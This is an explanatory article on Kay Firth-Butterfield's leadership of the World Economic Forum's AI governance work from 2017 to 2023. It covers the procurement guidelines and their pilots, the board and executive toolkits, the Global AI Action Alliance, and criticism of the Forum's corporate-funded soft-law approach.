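# Kay Firth-Butterfield's work as head of AI at the World Economic Forum, 2017–2023

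## What was Firth-Butterfield's job, and how did the Forum's AI team work?

Kay Firth-Butterfield is a British barrister and former part-time judge who led the World Economic Forum's work on artificial intelligence (AI) from the autumn of 2017 until April 2023. The Forum, based in Geneva, runs the annual meeting of political and business leaders at Davos. Firth-Butterfield's team worked from San Francisco and wrote guidelines and toolkits on the use of AI, such as how a government should buy it or what company directors should ask about it. The team then looked for governments and companies willing to try them out.

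All of this was soft law, the usual name for guidelines, standards and codes that influence conduct without being legally binding. Firth-Butterfield spoke of governance "with a small g", which included everything from informal norms and certification to formal regulation, but her team's own output was almost entirely soft law. People can ignore soft law, and much of how the team worked makes sense as an attempt to get round that.

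### What the Forum is and who pays for it

Klaus Schwab founded the Forum in 1971 as a not-for-profit foundation. Since 2015 it has held a special status under Swiss law as an "international organization for public-private cooperation", according to *Our Institutional Framework* (2023), a chapter of its annual report. It is not a treaty body, though that phrase makes it sound like one, and it cannot pass rules, inspect companies or fine anybody. It works through what the same chapter calls "dialogue, debate and commitments for action", so its influence depends on who attends and what they agree to do afterwards.

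The Forum gets most of its money from companies. In the year to June 2023, Firth-Butterfield's last there, partnerships and memberships brought in 264 million Swiss francs, according to the World Economic Forum's *Our core functions*. There were 845 partnerships, a record. The accounts in the Forum's *Annual Report 2022-2023* (2023) put direct funding, with grants mainly from public institutions and foundations, at roughly 12% of revenue and the Davos meeting at 10%. Semafor's *Inside the Davos cash machine* (2024) put total revenue for about the same period at nearly $500 million, so partners' and members' fees would be something like three-fifths of the total. A Forum spokesman told Semafor that a business partnership starts at 15,000 francs a year and can cost 600,000.

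Doug Emslie, who founded a commercial events business, told Semafor that the Forum's non-profit designation was "bullshit" and amounted to companies not paying tax. The Forum answered that it puts any surplus back into its work. For the AI team, tax status matters much less than the fact that many of the organisations funding the Forum also make or use AI.

### The Centre and its method

The AI team belonged to the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, the Forum's technology policy arm, which opened in March 2017. ("Fourth Industrial Revolution" is the Forum's phrase for the current wave of new technologies.) When Firth-Butterfield gave an interview to New Zealand's *Otago Daily Times* in early 2018, AI was one of the Centre's eight portfolios, which also included drones, blockchain and autonomous vehicles.

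San Francisco was the hub of a network. By January 2020 the Forum was also running centres in China, India and Japan, and host governments were running affiliates in six more countries, with Rwanda, Turkey and Brazil about to join, as the Forum announced in *More than 20 Governance Protocols Created or Piloted to Accelerate Impact* (2020). Two years later the network had 15 centres and a combined staff of 200, and China was no longer on the list. National public or private bodies shared the cost of most centres, according to the Forum's *Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2022). The network continued after Firth-Butterfield left, and the Forum's *The Fourth Industrial Revolution Network 2024–2025 Impact Report* (2026) lists 24 centres in 18 countries.

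Firth-Butterfield told Houlahan that her part of the Forum was a "do tank, not a think tank". She said planning and scoping a project took three months and creating it took nine. If a country was involved, it took another six months to run a pilot, a trial of the draft in a real organisation.

Projects started with a use of AI for which nobody yet had workable rules. A Global Artificial Intelligence Council was partly responsible for finding these uses. It was one of several councils of policymakers and technical leaders that the Forum announced in January 2018. Workplace Insight (2018) reported that the councils would also advise on the Centre's projects and serve as "early adopters" of the results.

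Staffing was probably the most distinctive part of the method. Much of the work fell to fellows, whom governments, companies and other organisations lent to the Centre for particular projects. According to the trade publication RCR Wireless, members of the network sent staff to San Francisco for 12 to 18 months and committed to piloting what the project teams produced. UNICEF, the UN human rights office and the World Food Programme all joined on these terms. The length of a secondment closely matches Firth-Butterfield's timetable, since 12 months covered the planning and drafting, and 18 covered the pilot as well. Fellows could therefore take a document they had helped write back to an employer that had already promised to test it. By 2022 the network had more than 50 fellows from government, business and universities.

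The team gathered what Firth-Butterfield called a core community around each project. The work was always multistakeholder, the Forum's word for work that governments, companies, academics and civil society groups draw up jointly. She described the process in an early 2020 interview with Insider Trends, *How the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution is helping invent an AI wheel*. Sometimes an outsider led the drafting. A McGill University professor ran the project on bias in hiring software, and the software company Salesforce led one on the responsible use of technology. Drafts also went out for comment, and over 100 companies responded to the one for company boards. When a text was too general for everyday use, the team added something more practical. The procurement project, on how public bodies buy AI, first produced high-level guidelines and then a workbook for purchasing officers.

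The pilot was meant to reveal problems with the draft. The team then revised the text and offered it to other centres, so a document first tried in Britain might go next to the United Arab Emirates or Bahrain, and then perhaps to India. Centres outside San Francisco could also make revisions. The Brazilian centre produced the second version of the procurement toolkit after trials in São Paulo's subway and a city hospital. Firth-Butterfield said that every government had realised it must do something about AI, and that instead of each reinventing the wheel, they could use one that the Forum's community had invented.

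The method was based on "agile governance", the subject of a Forum white paper. *Agile Governance Reimagining Policy-making in the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2018), a summary by the Greek research unit URENIO, defines the term as policymaking that is adaptive, human-centred, inclusive and sustainable. According to the summary, this approach is needed because new technologies now spread faster than in earlier industrial revolutions, whether or not anyone has built a system to govern them. That makes a draft that its users can test and rewrite within 18 months look attractive compared with a statute that takes years.

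The Forum's own count gives little indication of how often the whole cycle was completed. In January 2020 it announced "more than 20" governance protocols in its headline and "almost 20" in the text below. The figure covered all the Centre's technologies and counted protocols "created or piloted", so it did not separate untested drafts from tested protocols. The best example of the full method working at that date came from the drone team. Rwanda had spent a year applying drone rules that the Centre had helped to design, and the Forum reported that it was working with more than 15 other countries on adopting them. If the Forum's account is right, this was a good result, but the rules were binding because Rwanda's government had the power to regulate its own airspace and wanted to use it. AI guidelines also needed a partner with the power and the will to make them binding.

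### Firth-Butterfield's route to the post and out of it

Firth-Butterfield came to AI work from human rights law. As a barrister in England, she sat part-time as a judge, which barristers can do before seeking a permanent appointment. She recalled in a 2020 podcast for MIT Sloan Management Review that it "wasn't the culmination of a career in the law" that she wanted. She had moved to the United States in 2008 to teach and to work on human trafficking. A 2011 book that came out of that research ended with a chapter on humans and intelligent machines, according to *Kay Firth-Butterfield*, a biography from the University of Notre Dame's Lucy Family Institute for Data & Society.

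By her own account, Firth-Butterfield moved into the industry by luck. On a ten-hour flight from London to Austin, Texas, in 2014, she met the head of the AI company Lucid.ai, who asked her as they left the plane to be its chief AI ethics officer. At Lucid.ai she set up and led a panel of outside advisers that considered how the firm should develop its product and to whom it should sell. From 2015 she was also vice-chair of an initiative on ethical design at the IEEE, the engineers' professional association, which publishes voluntary technical standards. Before joining the Forum, she had therefore spent three years working on ways to guide AI without legislation, first within a firm and then across a profession. The Forum's method applied much the same approach to governments.

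Houlahan reported that the Forum recruited her in September 2017, and Business Insider's *This former judge is heading the World Economic Forum's approach to AI*, from August 2018, also dates her arrival to "last fall". At Davos in January 2018 the Forum billed her as Project Head for AI and machine learning (the branch of AI in which software learns from data), a more modest title than the one most profiles use. A Cambridge University biography from those years, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Kay Firth-Butterfield*, uses the same title. By Davos 2020 she was Head of AI and Machine Learning. She also became a member of the Forum's executive committee, according to its own biography of her, *Kay Firth-Butterfield*.

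She left the Forum in April 2023, after five and a half years according to an early 2024 profile in TIME; the Notre Dame biography rounds this up to six. By June 2023 Firth-Butterfield was introducing herself, in the lecture slides *Why does AI need to be Trustworthy and the axis of power*, as executive director of the Centre for Trustworthy Technology, a new non-profit in the Forum's network of centres. The consulting firm Deloitte (2023) had announced in January that it was a founding sponsor of the centre and would have a seat on its board. In November the advisory firm Cantellus Group (2023) described her as chief executive of Good Tech Advisory, a consultancy, so by then she had either left the centre or taken on a second role.

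### What the team produced

The main products, in rough order of date:

- September 2019: draft guidelines on children and AI, with UNICEF. In the same month the British government adopted the procurement guidelines, and the full toolkit, AI Procurement in a Box, followed in June 2020.
- By January 2020: a toolkit on AI for company boards. A companion for senior executives came later.
- By January 2020: a checklist, made with the government of Singapore, on which companies could assess their own use of AI against a model framework.
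- By January 2020: the Responsible Use of Technology framework, a step-by-step way of bringing ethics and human rights into product development. It came from a group of "ethics executives" at more than forty technology companies.
- Under way in early 2020: the McGill professor's toolkit on AI in hiring, for people in human resources who were thinking of using such software and needed to think through its effects.
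- 2020 to 2022: a framework for limits on facial recognition. The work began with the French government.
- 2021: the Global AI Action Alliance, which brought companies and other organisations together around responsible AI.
- 2021–22: governance principles for quantum computing, a sign of how far the team's remit had stretched beyond AI.

The facial recognition framework had the widest reported adoption. In 2022 the Forum reported that Interpol had adopted it and that it was mandatory in Interpol's 190 member countries. The claim that it was mandatory is hard to believe, because Interpol helps national police forces cooperate and has no authority to give them orders.

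### Should companies help to write the rules?

The team's method relied on companies for staff, comments and trials, which left it open to a complaint that critics had made about the Forum in general for years. Opponents of a partnership agreement between the Forum and the United Nations called it a "disturbing corporate capture of the UN" and a step towards "privatised global governance", as quoted in Wikipedia's article *World Economic Forum*. The Transnational Institute, a Dutch think tank, holds that gatherings such as Davos are quietly taking over work that belongs to governments. Neither was talking about AI toolkits, but the argument applies to them too. A company that helps to draft guidance on its own products can steer it towards duties that it already meets. People affected by those products, such as job applicants screened by an algorithm, do not pay partnership fees or send fellows.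 A government that has a respectable guideline may also feel less need to legislate.

Firth-Butterfield's own pitch to business partly supports the critics' argument. When Insider Trends asked what companies gained from the work, she said that governments were already thinking about AI and that it was "better to be part of the conversation than have something imposed upon you".

In its defence, the Forum calls itself independent and "not tied to any special interests", but that assertion settles little. Its practical arguments are better. Companies know how the systems work and where a rule would fail, and governments often do not, so Firth-Butterfield thought each side needed to hear the other's problems. She also expected policies to be more powerful in the long run if many people had helped create them, a serious point for soft law because it depends on people's willingness to follow it.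 *Global Technology Governance*, a Forum white paper on the multistakeholder approach, urged governments to open policymaking to new participants and to base it on human rights and ethics. The members were not all companies, and UNICEF and the UN human rights office could send fellows on the same terms as a software firm. A guideline also had no effect until a government or company chose to adopt it.

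The two sides disagree more about why AI does harm than about the Forum's finances. Firth-Butterfield told the MIT Sloan podcast that in her experience companies want to do the right thing, and that when they go wrong it is often because they don't understand the technology well. If so, a toolkit written with them is a sensible remedy, though a much weaker one when a company understands the harm and profits from it.

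Facial recognition looks like a case of that second sort, and Firth-Butterfield thought so too. She had appeared on a panel with Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, who wanted regulation partly because a company that was careful about whom it sold to would lose sales to companies that were not. She agreed that the technology needed some form of regulation, though her main worry was what a state could do with the power to watch everyone. Smith's argument can be used for or against the theory of corporate capture. A large company was asking for binding rules, which the theory would not predict, but those rules would have restrained its less scrupulous competitors.

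## What did the procurement guidelines ask of governments, and what happened when they were tried?

Procurement was a natural subject for the Forum because a government that buys AI can make demands of the seller without passing a law. Governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, spend an average of about 12% of GDP on goods and services, according to the World Economic Forum's *Unpacking AI Procurement in a Box* (2022). If buyers on that scale insisted on fair and explainable systems, suppliers would have a reason to build them.

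Purchasing rules have a particularly strong influence on young markets, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box* (2020). A government's demands could set a baseline while the industry was still debating its own standards. Governments had already set standards this way for cybersecurity and cloud computing, according to the Forum's *Pilot* page on the British trials. The project, called "Unlocking Public Sector AI", also aimed to get cautious officials to buy more AI, and the Forum told companies that sensible guidelines would open new markets to them. These aims are compatible, though an official who mainly wants to buy quickly will probably skip the harder questions.

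The guidelines took ten months to draft, according to GovFresh's *UK will pilot AI government procurement guidelines co-designed with World Economic Forum*. Fellows from the Office for AI (then the British government's AI policy unit), Deloitte and Salesforce worked on them with Forum staff, and the data company Splunk was a partner. The Forum published the guidelines on 20 September 2019. Britain adopted its own version and agreed to run the first pilots. The full toolkit of June 2020 added a workbook, a report on the difficulties of implementing the guidelines, and case studies from Britain. By then more than 150 people and 15 countries besides Britain had taken part, according to the World Economic Forum (2020).

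Companies visibly influenced the guidelines. Five people led the writing of the 2020 edition, including a Splunk director of government affairs and a fellow from Deloitte, and three of its four boxes of examples and advice describe work by Google Cloud. Yet the drafters also told governments to consider independent audits and royalty-free licences, which suppliers often resist.

### The ten guidelines

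The Forum first advised governments to describe a problem and let suppliers propose the solution. Officials should explain in the request for proposal (RFP), the document that invites suppliers to bid, why AI seems relevant, but choose something else if a bidder has a better idea. The Forum also recommended buying in stages and gave Britain's GovTech Catalyst as an example. Five companies each received up to £50,000 to build a prototype in 12 weeks, and the best two then received up to £500,000 each to develop a product over the next year. Buying this way lets a government see something working before it commits most of the money, and lets a start-up compete without a long record of government contracts.

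Much of the work comes before the request for proposals. The Forum wanted buyers to first assess who might be affected and what could go wrong, including errors, bias and unintended consequences. Buyers can't finish this assessment until they know which system they will buy, so they should return to it at each decision point. Someone with the authority to stop the project should be responsible for the risks. Buyers should also ask bidders to identify risks, partly to find out how careful each bidder is.

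The guidelines said officials should check whether the necessary data exists, who controls it and whether it represents the people the system will affect. The request for proposals should disclose known faults in the data and ask bidders how they would deal with them. If bidders need sensitive data to prepare a proposal, the buyer can give them a representative sample, set a deletion date and ask for written confirmation that they have deleted it. The Forum also wanted buyers to follow any national AI strategy, review the relevant law, and assemble a team with expertise in policy, data, procurement, ethics and human rights.

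On accountability, the Forum held that public bodies cannot use an opaque algorithm to justify decisions about people's rights. It recommended asking for documentation of the training data and known biases, and in some cases a right to independent audit. It was less strict about explanation. An official might not need to know exactly how a model reached a result if the supplier could show which variables mattered most and how it had tested the model for discrimination. The Forum recognised that simpler models are easier to explain but may predict less well, and it left buyers to decide how much accuracy to give up.

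The remaining advice covered what happens after the purchase. A model can become less accurate as circumstances change, so the contract should provide for continued testing, staff training and maintenance by someone other than the original supplier. To avoid lock-in, where changing supplier becomes too difficult or expensive, buyers should consider open standards and settle who owns the algorithm and the data. The Forum wanted governments to aim to own the data and, at a minimum, to share ownership of the model's outputs.

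Nobody needs all of this for a spam filter, which the Forum ranked as the least risky public use of AI. It told officials to be stricter when:

- the data is sensitive or of doubtful quality, or people have not clearly consented to its use;
- the system will work in a closely watched field such as health, immigration or criminal justice;
- many people, or especially vulnerable people, could suffer serious effects;
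- mistakes could cost people money, credit, schooling or other opportunities;
- the system is central to the agency's work, replaces staff or operates with little human checking.

Policing and social services therefore called for particular scrutiny. The list has no thresholds, and the drafters admitted that officials could not use it to determine how risky their project was. They pointed to Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has four impact levels, from brief and reversible effects to permanent ones.

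The workbook in *AI Procurement in a Box* turned these factors into eight yes-or-no questions and linked the answers to requirements for the RFP. For example, a buyer without the skills to judge a system's performance should ask bidders for evidence of earlier uses, and ask whether they would accept an outside audit and how they would test for bias. This is a sensible way to compensate for missing expertise, but someone still has to judge the bidders' answers.

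The UK Government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* covered much the same ground in a different order, for central government departments that already knew British procurement law. They covered each stage of a purchase, from planning to the end of the contract, and named British purchasing routes. They added advice on liability and on retiring a system. The British text was blunter about opaque algorithms, with a guideline headed "Avoid Black Box algorithms and vendor lock in". Avoiding opaque algorithms helps prevent lock-in because another supplier can take over a system more easily if it can understand the outputs.

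### How São Paulo's subway used them

The fullest published example of the guidelines in use came from São Paulo Metro, which carries more than five million passengers a day. Track failures had caused 1,840 minutes of disruption over four years and affected about 460,000 passengers, largely because maintenance teams had to go onto the line. Metro wanted to monitor the rails in real time using sensors and cameras on trains. Software would analyse the images and help engineers decide where repairs were needed.

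The Forum's Brazilian centre tested four of the ten guidelines on this purchase in 2021. These concerned starting from a need, relevant law, a multidisciplinary team and early contact with the market. To start from a need, Metro used an *encomenda tecnológica*, a Brazilian procedure for commissioning something that does not yet exist and might not work. It was the first time Metro had used a procurement procedure designed for innovation. Metro also set up an independent board of specialists to assess the project's risks and reduce the suppliers' advantage in technical knowledge.

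The most original part was an algorithmic impact assessment, a structured review of whom an AI system could affect and how badly, which the Forum called Brazil's first. Brazilian auditors already recommended that this kind of RFP include a matrix of project risks. The centre adapted Canada's assessment to Brazilian law and added it to that matrix, so officials could consider the dangers of AI in paperwork they already had to complete. Metro then published both documents on its website.

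This was a good test of whether a public body could fit the guidelines into its own law. The ethical questions were much easier than they would be for a system used to decide people's benefits or prison sentences, because this one only involved a camera pointed at a rail. The World Economic Forum did not report whether Metro had bought the system or whether the system had reduced disruption.

### The other trials

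The second Brazilian pilot was at Hospital das Clínicas, the University of São Paulo's hospital complex and the largest in Brazil. It tested the guidelines on access to data, bias and accountability, but it was mostly preparation for AI. The hospital began connecting its more than 60 separate IT systems, with a shared data store, new departments and rules for anonymizing health records. The unfinished data store had already helped train a model that supports the diagnosis of COVID-19 from lung X-rays. The Brazilian team called this preparatory stage "phase zero" and concluded that the original toolkit had not covered it enough.

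In Britain, the Food Standards Agency and the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy used the guidelines in purchases. Verdict reported that NHSX, then the health service's digital arm, had also used the toolkit. The food agency's head of data and its AI lead had contributed to the guidelines, so at least one of the first testers already knew the text well and was well disposed towards it. A department unfamiliar with it would have been a harder test.

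The workbook describes four more purchases. The best results came from Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which supervises the 23,000 garages that carry out annual vehicle safety tests. Without mentioning AI, the agency asked for help finding garages that tested badly. Its suppliers built a model that grouped garages by behaviour, such as how long their tests took, and gave each a risk score. An examiner still decided whether to act on the score. Preparation time for enforcement visits halved and disciplinary action increased. But the agency had not planned properly for maintaining the model and later had to strengthen its own team. The World Economic Forum did not name this agency when it listed the guidelines' British users, so the case seems to support the advice rather than result from it.

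India's patent office, which handles about 55,000 applications a year, required bidders' models to be 75% accurate but did not define accuracy or supply historical data for training and testing them. The office dropped the requirement after bidders objected. Most procurement officials would not anticipate this mistake, and the guidelines' advice on data and staged development could have prevented it.

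The cases from the Gulf showed a conflict between speed and open competition. Dubai's electricity and water authority took five months to choose a supplier for a chatbot that would answer managers' questions about performance. It considered this too slow and created a faster process that included a list of pre-approved AI suppliers. Bahrain used a similar list to buy a system for forecasting demand for skills, then found that the list was incomplete and needed more new firms. Both governments were following the Forum's advice to use innovative procedures, but this made it harder to follow its advice about a level playing field.

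### Did the guidelines answer the hard questions?

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a specialist in procurement law, published a detailed criticism of the 2019 text soon after its release, in *'Experimental' WEF/UK Guidelines for AI Procurement*. He thought the sections on data were strong and that continued involvement by the supplier was a good idea. Elsewhere, he argued, the document worked "as an issue-spotting instrument rather than as a guidance tool". For instance, officials were supposed to balance trade secrets against transparency and make automated decisions open to challenge, which would require a purchasing department to settle questions on which legal scholars still disagreed.

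He also thought the guidelines required skills that most public bodies were far from having. A buyer had to understand its data well enough to describe the faults in it, and had to pay for a team of specialists. Some of the advice could even do harm, since asking bidders for examples of ethical work, with client references, would favour established companies over new ones. He recommended that other governments wait before adopting the text, and start with uses of AI that had little effect on individual rights.

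The World Economic Forum conceded part of this on its *Workbook* page, saying that the guidelines often explained what to do but gave "limited guidance on how to exactly do this". The workbook helped by providing dozens of sample questions for suppliers, with descriptions of what a good answer should include, which officials could use immediately. It made much less progress on the legal problems. Officials who wonder how to make an automated decision open to appeal will find a question about whether the RFP requires the supplier to provide an appeal mechanism. On intellectual property, the workbook includes a question about whether the two sides clearly understand who owns what. The 2020 guidelines also kept the line about client references. The British version asked only for examples of how a supplier had applied its approach to ethics, which is slightly easier for a new company to provide.

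His point about expertise has held up best, and the strongest support for it came from the Forum's own network. The Brazilian team reported in 2022 that many public bodies knew roughly what data they held but could not use it for AI, and that city governments were much less likely than state or federal ones to adopt AI. The team also said that a government unable to supply data will tend to buy from large companies that already have some. Purchases by the least expert governments would therefore open up the market less than purchases by others.

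The same team revised the toolkit's advice on human oversight. In 2020 the team had treated a person checking the system's output as a fairly dependable safeguard. The 2022 paper warned that checkers may come to trust the machine too much or overcorrect for errors they think they see. It recommended training, audits and enough time to do the job. It also suggested having people decide a random sample of cases without the algorithm, so that an agency could compare the two sets of decisions.

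### Is there evidence that buying shaped the market?

There is very little evidence of what the guidelines achieved. In the foreword to the 2022 paper, Firth-Butterfield and three Brazilian officials described them as "successfully implemented globally". The introduction lists use in Britain, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, India and Brazil, but adds the caveat that "more evidence is needed" that procurement can push the market towards safe and ethical AI. Both statements can be true, because a government can follow a guideline without affecting what suppliers sell to others.

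The paper also raised a problem for the theory itself, because governments get much of their AI without buying it. A 2020 study of American federal agencies found that they had built more than half of their AI tools themselves. In Brazil, the campaign group Transparência Brasil counted 44 public-sector tools. Public bodies had built at least 33 of them and another five came from partnerships with universities and research institutes, so at most six were commercial purchases. Procurement rules do not cover systems that agencies build themselves, and these may get less outside scrutiny than purchased ones. The Brazilian team therefore wanted impact assessments for all public-sector AI, whatever its origin. That would protect the public better but do little to influence companies.

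To improve the evidence, the team proposed measures for future pilots. Most count activity, such as workshops held, guidelines applied in an RFP or articles published about a project. The measure closest to testing the theory is whether suppliers sought certification for ethical AI. A proper test would follow suppliers after the contract to see whether they changed the product they sold to other customers.

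British institutions continued to favour regulating AI through government contracts. In his post *Some further thoughts on setting procurement up to fail*, Sanchez-Graells collected submissions supporting this approach from a parliamentary inquiry. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethics, wanted purchasing requirements to make companies meet public standards. As the title suggests, Sanchez-Graells thought this was asking too much of procurement.

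### Where the guidelines stand in Britain

In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies the social effects of AI, reviewed 16 documents relevant to British local councils, including laws and official guidance. It found that together they did not give councils a clear account of how to buy AI in the public interest. Sanchez-Graells had made a similar point about a single document five years earlier.

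The British guidelines were still on the government's website on 24 February 2025, the date on a printed copy of the Office for AI's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2025). The Procurement Act 2023 came into force that day and, for most new purchases, replaced the 2015 regulations that the guidelines describe as probably the most relevant law for AI. That month the government also published an AI Playbook for civil servants, which includes advice on buying AI, and a procurement policy note, PPN 017, with sample questions about bidders' use of AI. The older guidelines' advice on defining a problem and checking the data is still useful, but their account of the law is out of date.

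## What did the board toolkit and the Global AI Action Alliance set out to change?

Procurement guidelines apply only to the systems that governments buy. Companies also build and buy a great deal of AI, and Firth-Butterfield's team had no contract through which to influence them. It turned to boards of directors, which already oversee a company's managers on behalf of shareholders and others with a stake in the company. A board appoints the top executives, reviews strategy and risk, and is responsible for the accuracy of the accounts, but leaves daily operations to management.

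Firth-Butterfield thought many boards were unprepared to do this for AI. She told Fortune that they did not really understand the technology and had to make decisions about it "without any tools to do so" (Vanian, *World Economic Forum Wants to Help Companies Avoid the Pitfalls*, 2019). Her example of what could go wrong was hiring software, which may pick out only white men as the best candidates if a company trains it on records of past hiring.

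### The board toolkit

On 17 January 2020, a few days before that year's Davos meeting, the World Economic Forum released *Empowering AI Leadership*, a toolkit for boards. It took a year and involved more than 100 companies and technology experts, according to the Forum's *Artificial Intelligence Toolkit Helps Companies Protect Society and Their Business* (2020). Fellows from Accenture, IBM, Saudi Aramco, the Spanish bank BBVA and the Japanese drinks company Suntory wrote it with Forum staff, and Ana Rollán of BBVA led the project. The law firm Latham & Watkins and the Australian Institute of Company Directors also contributed. Accenture and IBM sell AI services, so they had an interest in boards being enthusiastic about AI as well as careful with it.

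The toolkit has 13 modules and a glossary. Eight modules cover strategy: brand, competition, customers, cybersecurity, operations, people and culture, technology, and sustainable development. Four cover control: audit, ethics, governance and risk. The remaining module covers duties that apply to nearly every topic. The Forum therefore gave twice as many modules to using AI well as to controlling it, although the strategy modules also cover matters such as public trust and staff diversity.

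The toolkit is divided into modules to match the way boards work. Boards usually give detailed work to committees, such as an audit committee that examines the accounts, and directors sit on the ones that suit their experience. A member of the audit committee can read the audit module and skip the one on brands. The Forum advised directors to read every module if they could, and strongly recommended the ethics module to all of them.

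Every subject module begins with an explanation of the topic and the board's responsibilities for it. The oversight tools come next and are mostly lists of questions and worksheets. Each module ends with a suggested agenda for the board's discussion and a list of further reading.

The World Economic Forum based the board's responsibilities on the G20/OECD Principles of Corporate Governance, an international standard for how boards should behave. One principle is that directors should act on a fully informed basis. The Forum took this to mean that they must make an honest effort to learn how management uses AI, what benefits it expects and what risks it is taking. This was probably the cleverest part of the design, because directors could ignore a new AI ethics code from the Forum but would find it harder to ignore a duty they already had. The principles are not legally binding, though company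 law in many countries imposes a similar duty of care.

### What a director would ask

The module on governance shows how the toolkit was supposed to work in practice. At its centre is a ten-page worksheet for deciding who in the company is responsible for what, which a board completes in four steps:

1. Go through a list of 37 activities that may need oversight, from writing a code of ethics to planning for a system's failure. Cross out those that don't apply and add any that are missing.
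2. Ask whether anybody oversees each activity now, and whether they are independent and well informed enough to do it. If not, consider whether to train or replace the members of an existing committee before creating a new one.
3. Decide whether the company needs an ethics board for AI, and which committee of the main board should deal with the subject.
4. Give each activity to particular committees and executives, and record whether they oversee, approve, decide, recommend, advise, carry out the work or simply receive information.

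The worksheet goes into considerable detail about individual systems. Suppose that management wants to introduce the kind of hiring software that worried Firth-Butterfield. Using the module, a director could ask:

- What objective will the software have, and who approved it?
- Does the training data represent the people who will apply, or does it reproduce a skewed set of past decisions?
- Will a person make each decision, have the power to override the software, or play no part?
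- How much accuracy would the company give up for a fairer or more transparent model?
- How can somebody who thinks the software treated them unfairly ask for a review?
- What level of performance would count as failure, and what would the company do then?

These questions are useful because a manager who cannot answer them finds that out before the software rejects anyone. Recording the person responsible also makes it harder to assume that a colleague has checked. But the module contains no thresholds for acceptable bias and no method for choosing between accuracy and fairness. A director who knows little about AI could ask about skewed data, receive a confident answer and have no way of judging it. Purchasing officers had the same difficulty with the procurement workbook. The Forum's partial remedy for directors was access to qualified advisers at no personal cost.

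The World Economic Forum's *Governance* also includes practical advice on boardroom politics. It suggests that whoever leads the first discussion find out beforehand which directors want to move quickly and which are worried or uninterested. It advises boards to ask whether an ethics board could make decisions "unimpeded by commercial interests", and what objections people in the company have to creating one. Its examples of such boards include the one at Lucid, Firth-Butterfield's former employer. Its list of activities needing oversight includes the company's own lobbying on AI laws, which few AI ethics codes would have covered.

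The case for doing this work was largely commercial. The module cites a 2018 survey in which 24% of respondents had completely overhauled an AI system because its results were inconsistent, biased or hard to explain. The ethics module warns that neglecting such problems could drive away clients, partners and employees, as VentureBeat reported in *World Economic Forum launches toolkit to help corporate boards build AI-first companies* (2020). Appealing to self-interest makes sense with directors, because they owe duties to the company. But the appeal is much weaker when AI harms job applicants the company would never have hired than when it harms customers who can leave.

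### Was it too general, and did boards use it?

A reviewer for Forbes, writing within days of the release, called the toolkit "high level" but did not think this a serious fault, because boards have broad but shallow oversight and don't need much detail. The reviewer's sharper complaint was that the introduction wrongly attributes the recent breakthrough in AI to a practical way of building systems that learn. The reviewer remembered deep learning models from the 1980s that nobody had the computing power to run, and saw cloud computing as the real breakthrough. The reviewer also objected that a list of core techniques mixed types of model with methods for training them, but liked the layout, the glossary and its short definition of bias.

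The point about computing power is fair, though the introduction also credits faster processors, better networks and cloud computing. The reviewer who called the toolkit high level had looked only at the overview and the ethics section. The governance worksheet is too detailed. A board that meets a few times a year would struggle to discuss its 37 activities properly, and would probably hand the whole document to the managers it was supposed to oversee.

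There is little evidence that boards used the toolkit. The Forum said directors had tested the analysis on boards that piloted it, but didn't name the boards or describe what changed as a result. The Australian Institute of Company Directors promoted the toolkit to its members through an article by Firth-Butterfield, *Directors, are you up to speed on the ethics of AI*. The institute had helped make the toolkit, so the article shows only that the toolkit reached directors through a channel they were likely to trust. A useful test would have been to compare the questions boards asked about AI before and after using the toolkit, and check whether management had then altered or cancelled any projects.

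### A version for executives

Senior executives wanted a guide of their own. "The C-suite said, 'What about us?'" Firth-Butterfield joked to Vanian in 2019. Her team had also found many companies outside the technology industry that planned to use AI, and she thought their managers needed help. The executive toolkit appeared on 12 January 2022. Contributors included people from Deloitte, PwC and the consultancy Best Practice AI, as well as Theodoros Evgeniou, a professor at the business school INSEAD, which provided supporting research.

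Executives have to make and carry out the plan that directors evaluate, so the executive toolkit is organised by the stages of an AI project rather than by committee, as the board version is. Its questions start with what AI could do for the business, then cover strategy, staff and organisational change, with particular attention to responsible AI. According to Sarkar and Evgeniou (2022), in *Artificial intelligence*, it also includes questions about sustainability and industrial uses. They argued that on a subject this complicated, asking the right questions can matter as much as finding the right answers. The toolkit also offers some possible answers.

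INSEAD Knowledge's *AI*, an article about the toolkit, gives more practical advice than most writing on AI ethics. It recommends starting with simple models that people can explain, rather than complex ones that are slightly more accurate but much harder to interpret or deploy. According to the article, executives usually underestimate how long it takes to clean and prepare data, and data scientists tend to pursue the most accurate model without understanding the business. One large North American bank had corrected its data so that its credit-scoring system would not exclude eligible applicants from minority groups. Technical staff did the work, but the article attributes the robust process to executives' willingness to pay for it.

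In this example a fairer system also brought the bank more eligible borrowers, but executives need more help when ethics and profit conflict. The World Economic Forum's *C-Suite Toolkit Helps Executives Navigate the Artificial Intelligence Landscape* (2022) ends its account of the toolkit with a request for organisations to pilot it and share what they learned. The Forum had recruited governments to try the procurement guidelines, but it asked for volunteers to try the toolkit after publishing it, which made it much less likely that anyone outside the companies would learn the results.

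### The Global AI Action Alliance

By 2021, more than 175 organisations had proposed ethical principles for AI, according to the World Economic Forum's *Supplemental Information* (2021), but the difficulty was getting people to apply them. On 28 January 2021, during an online version of Davos, the Forum launched the Global AI Action Alliance to speed up the adoption of "inclusive, trusted, and transparent AI". More than 100 companies, governments, international organisations, non-profits and academics joined at the start.

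The alliance was meant to spread existing good practice. Members would pick out promising tools, try them in their own organisations, share what they learned and expand whatever worked. They would also act together on new problems. *Product design to racial justice* (Fagenson, 2021) says the planned subjects included responsible product design, bias, benefits for neglected groups and access to justice as courts adopted AI. GCC Business News reported that non-profits such as EqualAI would support the projects. The alliance also planned a youth council.

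Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, co-chaired the steering committee with Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity that funds work on AI and data. Other members included the OECD, UNESCO and Sharan Burrow, general secretary of the International Trade Union Confederation. Burrow's presence mattered because workers often have AI imposed on them and had little part in writing the board toolkit. Devex reported in *New alliance aims to draw unheard voices into ethical AI conversation* that Dhar thought AI was in "too few hands", though not necessarily the wrong ones.

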